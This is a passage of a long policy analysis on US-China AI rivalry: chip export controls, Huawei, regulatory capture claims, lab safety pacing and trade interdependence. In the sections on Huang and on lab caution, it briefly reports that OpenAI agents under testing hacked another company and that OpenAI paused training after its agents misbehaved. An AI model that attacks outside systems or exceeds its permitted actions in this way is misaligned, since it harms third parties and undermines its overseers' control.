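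DeepSeek seemed to refute the theory when it nearly matched American models with far less money. Amodei replies that an efficiency gain helps a laboratory with more chips at least as much as one with fewer. If a new technique halves the cost of training, a laboratory with ten times the compute can use it too and stay far ahead. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to such techniques. Amodei doesn't expect smuggling to defeat the controls either, since traders can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but hardly a hundred billion.

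Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI by closing two gaps. Chinese companies smuggle restricted chips or use them in data centres abroad, and they train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. If Washington closes neither gap, the paper expects the two countries to be nearly level in 2028.

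At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is exaggerated, because most buyers use these chips for ordinary commercial work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he rejects treating AI as a matter of trade policy. He proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

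China is short of capital as well as chips, contrary to what Chhabra told the Senate. Anthropic itself writes in *2028* that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also lists limited capital as a constraint. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Even if Washington lifted every export control, those companies could not buy chips on the scale that American companies do unless the Chinese state paid for them.

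Anthropic would gain commercially from the policy it recommends, because its Chinese competitors would have weaker models and fewer rivals would bid for scarce chips. Amodei has played down the first benefit, saying at Davos that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese model (TBPN Digest, *Dario Amodei at Davos*, 2026). But competition has since grown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites data showing that some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks on one tracking platform at around a fifth of the cost of American models.

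Chhabra answers the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has given up sales for security. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by businesses based in China. That must have cost it money, though he gave no figure. He then asked the government to consider similar limits for the whole sector, which would impose the same cost on Anthropic's American rivals. Anthropic might well support chip controls even if they did nothing for safety, so its support is weak evidence that they help, but its claims about chips still have to be judged on the facts.

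### How soon China could do without American chips

One argument against a ban is that it would strengthen Huawei by giving it more customers. Those customers would provide revenue to spend on better chips, and their engineers would improve Huawei's software as they used it. Eventually Huawei could compete abroad as well.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but called that period "almost irrelevant". He expected the decisive contest in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, based on the two companies' production plans.

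Huang and Amodei could therefore both be right about Huawei. A ban might leave Chinese laboratories weaker in 2028 but their chip supplier stronger in 2038. Which matters more depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to shift the balance of power between countries, and on whether an early lead lasts. A few years' advantage might not justify losing the Chinese market for good if AI's effects come gradually, as businesses and factories adopt it, but it could matter a great deal if AI soon does most of the work of improving itself.

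Anthropic also doubts that sales would hold Huawei back. Beijing began subsidising its chip industry years before the controls, and an executive at a Chinese cloud company, quoted in *2028*, dismissed the worry that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. The executive presumably wanted the chips, so his assurance is weak evidence. The early subsidies are stronger evidence, and they suggest that Beijing would support Huawei whatever Washington did, although a ban still gives Huawei customers that subsidies alone might not.

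### Huang on speed and safety

Huang considers the choice between speed and safety a false one, so his argument doesn't depend on having a lead that makes room for caution. According to the Free Press Journal, he told CBS News in September 2026 that the country should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", and that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* that he also believes AI needs no new laws because market forces can manage its risks.

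Huang has allowed for slowing down in one situation, saying at the All-In Summit that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Within days of that remark, he told CBS that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* dates the summit to 14 September, and Bloomberg reported the CBS interview on 18 September. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts the two remarks but wrongly presents the change as a hardening over several weeks. Later that month Huang went further, saying that laboratories unable to control their systems should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026).

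These remarks are more consistent than Dina suggests. Huang wants each laboratory to judge whether it is in control and to stop if it isn't, while everyone else continues at full speed. He also favours testing, independent evaluation and oversight similar to a financial audit, which is close to the first step of Amodei's plan. He and Amodei disagree about whether laboratories that still feel in control should slow down together, and whether the law should require them to.

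Huang's approach relies on laboratories to recognise a loss of control and admit it, even though admitting it would lose them customers. His promise about shipping covers finished products, but the OpenAI models that hacked another company in July were still being tested. Market forces would not have helped much either. Customers can leave a laboratory whose products fail them, but the hacked company could not have protected itself by choosing a safer supplier.

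### Whether developers would spend a lead on safety

Amodei argues that withholding chips would give the United States a lead, and that it could use part of that lead to be careful. In an example he gave ChinaTalk, if the United States were two years ahead, its laboratories could spend six months making their systems safe and still be a year and a half ahead. If the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down. A country can also get ahead by accelerating, but that uses up the time it wanted for caution, while holding back the rival widens the gap without using up that time.

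The current American lead is too small for his example. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and adds two months because American laboratories often keep their best models in-house for a while. Sacks drew the opposite lesson from a similar estimate of six to nine months, saying that "every month counts".

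Withholding chips could widen the American lead over China, though by how much can only be roughly estimated. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead through distillation. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling extends the lead equally, each adds about three and a quarter months before distillation.

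By this rule, chip sales that doubled China's compute would shorten the US lead by about three months, and halving China's supply would lengthen it by the same amount. Anthropic cites a study that projects an 11-to-1 US advantage in compute if Washington tightens its controls. If distillation also stopped, that advantage would give a lead of about 11 months, just short of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. A 24-month lead would require roughly 170 times China's compute. These estimates are only a guide, because the studies count compute differently and compute may become more valuable as AI does more of the research. They suggest that stopping distillation would add about as much to the lead as cutting China's chips by three-quarters.

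By the same arithmetic, caution would set a laboratory back less than it seems. A laboratory that halved its research compute would also lose about three months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the Chinese laboratory put all its compute into research, the American one could use twice as much compute for research, pull further ahead and still have 43 per cent of its own left for safety, security or customers. Delaying releases could reduce the lead even less. If American laboratories held back each model for an extra six months, ChinaTalk argues, Chinese ones would also wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

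So American laboratories would have room to be more careful, but they might not use it. Anthropic's own writing supports both possibilities. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that a temporary lead could be "parlayed into a durable advantage". In the favourable scenario of *2028*, the American lead is still growing and gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, while the laboratories continue to release much stronger models. Parrack's figures show that the lead could grow even with more safety work, but the paper does not say how much of the lead anyone should give up.

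Some companies have recently put safety ahead of speed. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and it later delayed training its next model. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release after its agents misbehaved. A specific danger or accident prompted most of these decisions, and none of them clearly depended on how far behind China was. Over the same period, according to Amodei, the industry sped up sharply. So far American developers seem to have used most of their advantage in compute to go faster.

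American AI companies share a lead over China, but they also compete with each other. If Anthropic used six months of that lead for safety work, OpenAI could overtake it long before a Chinese laboratory did. A wider lead over China would not change this. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a single law could bind all the American companies, and his November essay outlines one that includes limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Without such a law or agreement, withholding chips gives the laboratories extra time that none of them has a commercial reason to use for safety work. President Trump opposes slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

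In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Amodei takes the danger of losing control seriously, so by his own reasoning, a lead that nobody uses to make AI safer could be of little value even to the country that holds it.

Withholding chips may also change how China behaves. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If chip controls doubled the lead but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, that limit would stay the same. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's pacing proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered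 the Hardest Test*.

Anthropic expects talks with China on safety to go best when the United States has a large lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI to win a slowdown on both sides. Such a threat works only if Washington would not carry it out once China agreed. Chip controls are one way to throttle a rival, but Amodei wants to keep them in place while the two governments negotiate, so under his plan Washington would have to offer China something else.

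## The case that talk of a race and of safety serves the leading companies

Most of the people who argue for racing, slowing down or withholding chips would profit if others believed them. Critics of the industry often make three accusations at once: that companies invoke China to get public money and avoid regulation, that the leading laboratories want everyone to slow down because they are already ahead, and that companies warn about the dangers of AI to advertise how powerful it is. Any one of these could be true of a company without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

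### China as a case for subsidies and against rules

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that talk of an arms race with China helps American AI firms gain government support, portray regulation as a threat to national security, and seem too strategically important to fail. According to the institute, industry representatives have used the arms-race argument against a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. OpenAI has also claimed that training models on copyrighted work is a matter of national security.

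These cases show that companies find the argument useful, but not that it decided any vote. The institute notes that the argument also hurts chip makers, because officials who accept it restrict exports. Nvidia has promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should build its own AI, which would require buying chips. The company therefore gains when many governments compete, but loses when Washington treats competition with China as a security problem.

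Politicians can also use the race argument against the laboratories. In September 2026, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for regulation, President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

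### Slowing down as protection for the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that should restrain them to serve their own interests. The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

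The cost of complying with a rule can also keep competitors out. An audit that cost $20 million a year would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Townhall contrasts audits with legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. The magazine complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability. In November he wrote that regulation should not weaken liability, which answers much of the complaint.

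Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would exempt the start-up. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The imaginary audit would cost a company that had just reached the revenue threshold 4 per cent of its revenue, which would be a real handicap for a challenger but probably wouldn't stop it.

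Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits. It has more to fear from a regulator with the power to block releases, because it publishes open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process that drug companies design to be so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Whatever Amodei's motives are, testing before release would probably burden open models more than closed ones, so legislators have to consider the effect on competition.

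David Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered Amodei's September essay with "go ahead". He argued in the post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. He said they already have selfish reasons to do so, because customers prefer predictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to lawsuits. If they insisted on getting their preferred rules before slowing down, he would take that as a bid for regulatory capture.

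Sacks is right that a leader can slow down on its own, at least by the length of its lead. But he also suggested that the two companies simply agree not to build superintelligence, while ridiculing the idea that they needed an antitrust exemption. Such an agreement between dominant competitors carries an obvious legal risk. Within a week, subscribers had sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

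Recent events fit the regulatory capture argument poorly in one respect. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and The New Indian Express remarks that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. According to the same article, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, which they said would entrench the top three laboratories. If Anthropic is trying to capture the government, its opponents have so far had more success. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI were also protecting their own interests, since blocking a rule can be as profitable for a company as writing one.

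### Danger as advertising

*AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has suggested that alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks also serves as a sales pitch. A laboratory that warns its model can break into most software also advertises the model's capability. Companies that fear an attack may then buy the model to find their own weaknesses first. Huang has an interest too, because a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip orders.

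In Harvard Gazette's *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way* (2026), Cory Doctorow, a writer and campaigner against technology monopolies, says investors value a mature company at 10 to 20 times its yearly earnings and a technology company at about twice that. Investors often pay more because they expect the technology company to take over an existing industry. On those figures, about half of the company's value depends on that expectation. Many of its best employees are paid partly in shares, so part of their pay depends on it too.

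Doctorow also dismisses the danger itself, saying that language models are "nowhere near recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. His financial argument doesn't support this, because a story can appeal to investors and still be true. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80 per cent of the speed-up. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone, so full self-improvement has not arrived, but these findings make "nowhere near" hard to defend.

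A software engineer who blogs at Tech Trenches bases his own suspicion on timing. Amodei published his first pacing essay ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his second eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The blogger admits that he cannot prove anyone planned this. Such timing would have been hard to avoid, because between the two essays Anthropic released new models twice, published its share prospectus and went public. About six days in every seven in that period fell within eleven days of one of those events.

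The delay to Anthropic's next model is better evidence. Anthropic listed it among the risks to investors in its October prospectus, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The company could face legal action for a false statement there, so the delay is probably real. The shares rose about 7 per cent when Amodei publicised the delay on 30 November, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether investors see caution as a drawback or as good publicity.

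The July hack by OpenAI's agents is also hard to explain as marketing, since it exposed OpenAI to liability and calls for regulation. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says the American left had long suspected that AI risk was a marketing tactic but has largely dropped that view.

### Pacing as seen from China

Chinese state media accuse American AI companies of using talk of a race and of safety to serve their commercial interests. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher who once worked with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liu argues that when people believe a technology will decide the future of civilisation, they come to see its maker as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company, which raises the company's valuation and the barriers to its competitors. Xiao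 Qian of Tsinghua University adds that cheap Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wants to protect that business by restricting Chinese access to American technology. Another state newspaper, China Daily, said the American companies want to keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

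The newspapers speak for a government that wants the chip controls lifted, but part of their reading rests on Amodei's own statement that his measures could "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He regards that lead as necessary for safety, while the Global Times calls it hegemony. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang says it is contradictory to ask China to cooperate on pacing while trying to hold it back.

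China Daily does not deny the danger of AI, however. Chinese standards officials have also warned that AI may go beyond human control, even though their government would benefit from dismissing Amodei's warnings as propaganda.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics, believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself. He argues that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat" to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Karpf also notes that Anthropic asks the government to require tests and audits it already carries out, and he expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather see public agencies enforce the law. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable.

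Amodei has since moved closer to this position. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he proposed letting a public agency block the training of dangerous models. Karpf's objection still applies when legislators draft such a law, because they will depend on the companies for much of what they know about the technology.

### When an interested speaker may be right

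A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from it. Alberto points out that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it, and that he can want to satisfy investors and still care about other things.

Suppose a laboratory would warn of a danger 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and, because warnings help sales, 60 per cent of the time if it were not. A listener who thought the danger 50 per cent likely should raise that estimate to 60 per cent on hearing the warning, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the laboratory would give the warning whether or not the danger were real, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. Self-interest can therefore make a warning uninformative, but it cannot make the warning evidence of safety.

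A company's proposals are easier to judge than its warnings. One can ask who would bear the cost of a proposed rule, whether it would bind the proposer first, and whether people with nothing to gain reach the same conclusion. A cynical company is less likely to propose a rule that costs it money, or to adopt one before its rivals do. A proposal that does badly on all these questions may still be wise, but the case for it needs more than the proposer's word.

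### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Admitting outside evaluators burdens Anthropic too, because it exposes the company's secrets and mistakes. Anthropic was also the first to admit them. Six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Under the terms Infobae describes, Anthropic may remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

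The arrangement has been less open in practice. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its study of the company's research. The blogger thezvi, who wants more restraint than Amodei, praises the commitment but thinks the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

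People with different interests support inspection in principle, including Huang, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, but they disagree about who should inspect. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Karpf worries about how evaluators are paid. If they earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, he expects the money to come from people invested in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

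Bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent, avoids much of this problem because the supervisor employs the examiners and the law requires the bank to admit them. If a public agency chose and paid the evaluators, the proposal would do well on every question. At present Anthropic can influence who inspects it and how much they see, so its willingness to be inspected is weaker evidence than it first appears.

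### A speed limit proposed by the leader

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, with an exception for safety work. Whether this would protect the leader depends on the details. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival and each generation of models takes six months. The leader has the best model to itself for half the time. If both companies had to wait three months, each generation would take nine months, and the leader would have the best model to itself for only a third of the time. Both companies could sell each model for longer, but the wait would give the leader no extra advantage.

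The definition of a frontier model affects which companies would have to wait. Anthropic's trial rule covers only models that advance the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the law used that definition, a company that was catching up would not have to wait, and the delay would fall mostly on the leader. Amodei also proposes blocking models whose safety does not match their capability. This could have the opposite effect, because it would favour companies with large safety teams, such as Anthropic, and could hold a challenger back just as it drew level.

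Anthropic has accepted limits before the law requires them, but they are light. Its trial wait lasts 14 days, a sixth to a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders cannot confirm the original date for training the next model, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. Domani's *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c’è la sfida* reports that Tyler Cowen, an economist who advises Anthropic, called the slowdown Amodei suggested in September a momentary, apparent pause before an acceleration.

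Outside support for slowing down is broader than support for this particular limit. Most of the employees who signed the July statement have a stake in their companies, so they are not impartial. Support for slowing down from Thezvi and from the subscribers suing the laboratories counts for more. The subscribers accept that AI development should slow for safety but object to companies arranging it among themselves. None of this settles where a legal threshold should lie. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. A regulator would therefore have to rely heavily on the laboratories' own tests to decide which of them must wait.

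## The case that mutual dependence restrains the United States and China

Trade between the United States and China may restrain their rivalry. China needs advanced chips and the tools and software to make them, while American manufacturers need processed minerals and magnets from China. Some analysts argue that each government therefore holds back from its harshest trade measures for fear of retaliation.

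Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, compare this mutual dependence to the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, with economic disruption in place of nuclear war. The weaker country need not match the stronger one, as long as it can make an attack too damaging for the attacker. They expect several years of "unstable stability", in which disputes flare up and subside without a winner or a settlement. Asialink's *Managing Sino-American interdependence* draws the same comparison but notes that a misjudgement would do less damage than in a nuclear stand-off. That also weakens the deterrent, since a government that would never risk nuclear war may still risk a trade war.

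### How a supplier gains power over a rival

The power to retaliate comes from controlling the points through which most trade has to pass. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how such points arise. Businesses join the network that most others already use, and large suppliers can often charge less, so trade comes to run through a few hubs. Banks founded the messaging service SWIFT in the 1970s to speed up international payments. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. By then few large banks could do without it, and governments with authority over it could use it as a weapon, although nobody had built it for that purpose.

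A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or to shut a rival out (their "chokepoint effect"). Either way, it needs legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use that authority. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but the European Union has fragmented financial regulation and can use SWIFT for sanctions only when its members agree unanimously. No country has this kind of control over the oil market, because buyers can turn to many sellers.

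Washington and Beijing both meet the conditions. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate chip-design software. American export law also covers foreign goods made with American technology, so Washington can forbid a factory in Taiwan to supply a Chinese customer. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it can restrict supply at its own border wherever the ore was mined. Camba (2025) points out in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* that case-by-case licensing lets Chinese officials delay a shipment without declaring an embargo. If applicants have to explain how buyers will use the material, licensing may also let Beijing see into its rivals' supply chains.

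### Why expectations of future trade matter

Dependence can provoke aggression as well as prevent it. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that leaders who expect trade to continue have a reason to keep the peace, while those who expect to lose it may use force to secure supplies or to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a published debate about his book, Copeland explains how he measures dependence. He imagines two countries that each start with an economy of 100. Trade raises the first to 110, but because it has specialised, losing the trade would reduce it to 85. Its dependence is the difference, 25. Trade raises the second to 107, and losing it would leave 95, so its dependence is 12. The first country might get back to 100 within five years, but by then its rivals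 could have grown to 120 or 130. Chinese AI developers would face the same problem if they lost American chips, because their competitors would keep advancing while they waited for domestic ones.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is one of Copeland's main cases. After Washington cut off its oil, Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy, and it moved decisively towards war only when President Roosevelt would not relent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* raises a similar fear about Taiwan. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to building human-level AI with Taiwanese chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not.

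Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers, objects that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods before them, and left out rivals that stayed at peace, such as the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. Copeland's evidence is therefore better at showing how the loss of trade can lead to war than at showing how often trade prevents it.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

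Suppose a government would gain 30 by cutting off a rival's supplies but lose 100 if the rival retaliated, and it puts the chance of retaliation at 60 per cent. Its expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60, twice the gain, so it holds back. Now suppose it builds enough mines and refineries to replace half of what it buys from the rival. It would then lose only 50 if the rival retaliated. Its expected loss falls to 30, the same as the gain, so the threat no longer deters it.

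The rival can also build substitutes, which reduces the gain from cutting it off. If gains and losses shrink in proportion to the dependence each country has replaced, the results are as follows.

| Who has replaced half of its dependence | Gain from a cut-off | Expected loss from retaliation | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| Only the country considering a cut-off | 30 | 30 | No |
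| Only its rival | 15 | 60 | Yes |
| Both countries | 15 | 30 | Yes |

The balance can survive if both countries become less dependent at the same speed, but it fails when one gets well ahead. Kelly and Hirson warn of this danger in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*. In autumn 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised to reduce American reliance on Chinese rare earths within 18 to 24 months, which would mean by late 2027. Natalucci and Rebucci report estimates of at least five years for refining, and five to ten years for China to match foreign design software and lithography machines.

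If Bessent is right, the United States will be free to act first. By Copeland's reasoning, a Chinese government that believed Bessent would have a motive to use its leverage before it faded.

### How using leverage wears it out

In 2025 both governments tightened their controls, then agreed to a truce that suspended the newest ones for a year without repealing them. Natalucci and Rebucci treat this as evidence for their theory, because if the United States held all the power, China should have given way or retaliated only symbolically. Washington also refrained from new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce, according to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). This restraint is better evidence than the truce itself, because Washington had a separate reason to act.

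One truce is limited evidence, though, and Washington may have had motives other than fear of retaliation. Kelly and Hirson expected President Trump to be wary of inflation before the 2026 midterm elections. Some conservatives defend his restraint as a "tactical détente" that buys time to end American dependence on Chinese suppliers, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*. On that view, dependence restrains Washington only temporarily.

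Both countries are trying to escape their dependence on each other, as The Wire China (2025) reported soon after the truce. Each time one country cuts off supplies or threatens to, it gives the other a reason to build substitutes, which reduces its own future leverage. Farrell and Newman saw this happen after Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, which appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. China's mineral controls had a similar effect on its customers. Camba lists nearly $1 billion in planned US funding for mineral supply chains, an investment deal between the United States and Australia, and a South Korean task force. As a result, the AI race now extends to mines, refineries and chip factories.

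A threat also works only while the other side has something left to lose. The Stockholm think tank ISDP (2023) contrasts using possible future chip restrictions as leverage with the broad effort to suppress China's progress that Washington began in October 2022. Once China could no longer buy the best chips, Washington had less to threaten it with. Selling China somewhat weaker chips restores part of that leverage but also adds to China's compute.

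### Trading chip access for limits on AI

A trade truce does not slow AI training. It may speed up AI development, because a government afraid to tighten chip controls leaves its rival with more compute. Natalucci and Rebucci count Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell China a more advanced chip as a sign of improved relations. Mutual dependence would restrain AI itself only if one country supplied the other on the condition that the other country limited what its developers trained.

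Several proposals use chip access as a reward for accepting rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers four arrangements: national regulation, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a partnership of American and allied governments and companies. Access to the chips needed for frontier training is a key incentive to take part in each. Building such institutions may take decades, according to the paper. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal published by LawAI, states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI and coordinate their policies. The proposal relies on the allies' strong position in the chip supply chain.

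Inspectors could start by counting AI chips as they leave the factories. This looks feasible because, according to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, probably only two or three plants support the process used for most AI chips. The count would not show what buyers did with the chips, so a limit on training would also need reports and inspections at data centres.

The United States has already tied chip access to conditions. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a rule that the Biden administration issued in its last weeks. The rule capped most countries at about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, but let a company from one of them install up to about 320,000 if it met strict security requirements. American and allied companies with a general permit to build abroad had to notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. The rule excluded China, and the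 Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. It is only a partial precedent because it required security measures and notification in exchange for chip access but did not limit training by American companies at home. CSIS also warned that countries in the middle tier might respond by building their own alternatives or turning to open models, many of them Chinese.

China might well refuse such a bargain. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The Cairo Review's essay blames chip controls for blocking cooperation on safety. But the Swiss talks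 suggest that Beijing wanted the controls lifted, so an offer of chips would have value. The two governments also agreed in November 2024, while the controls were still in force, to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

Each side would also need to know the other was keeping its word, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls the assurance dilemma. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules give independent evaluators no ongoing role inside a laboratory, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

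Suppose that access to American chips is worth 40 to China, that secret training would gain it 20, and that Washington would cut off the chips if it detected the training. Cheating would leave China worse off only if the chance of detection was above one half. If Chinese chips replaced half the value of American ones, access would be worth 20, and even certain detection would do no more than cancel the gain from cheating. Such a bargain therefore weakens as China builds substitutes, as does the trade truce.

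American critics object to the chip sales themselves. When Trump allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that they would strengthen China's military. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the number of chips mattered more than the decision to sell, and argued for limiting shipments and using each one to bargain. Washington instead took a 25 per cent share of the revenue and set no limit on training. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China by September 2026. If Beijing is willing to go without them, offering more will give Washington little leverage.

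Washington has not decided what its chip controls are for. Rhodium Group, a research firm, distinguishes "foundational" from "transactional" controls and finds that the Trump administration is pursuing both. Washington can bargain only with controls it is prepared to lift, and Beijing cannot easily tell which ones those are.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November (Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). The channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not limit what AI systems either country can train. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*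 that Trump was still rejecting AI guardrails in public at the time.

### Who profits from dependence and from separation

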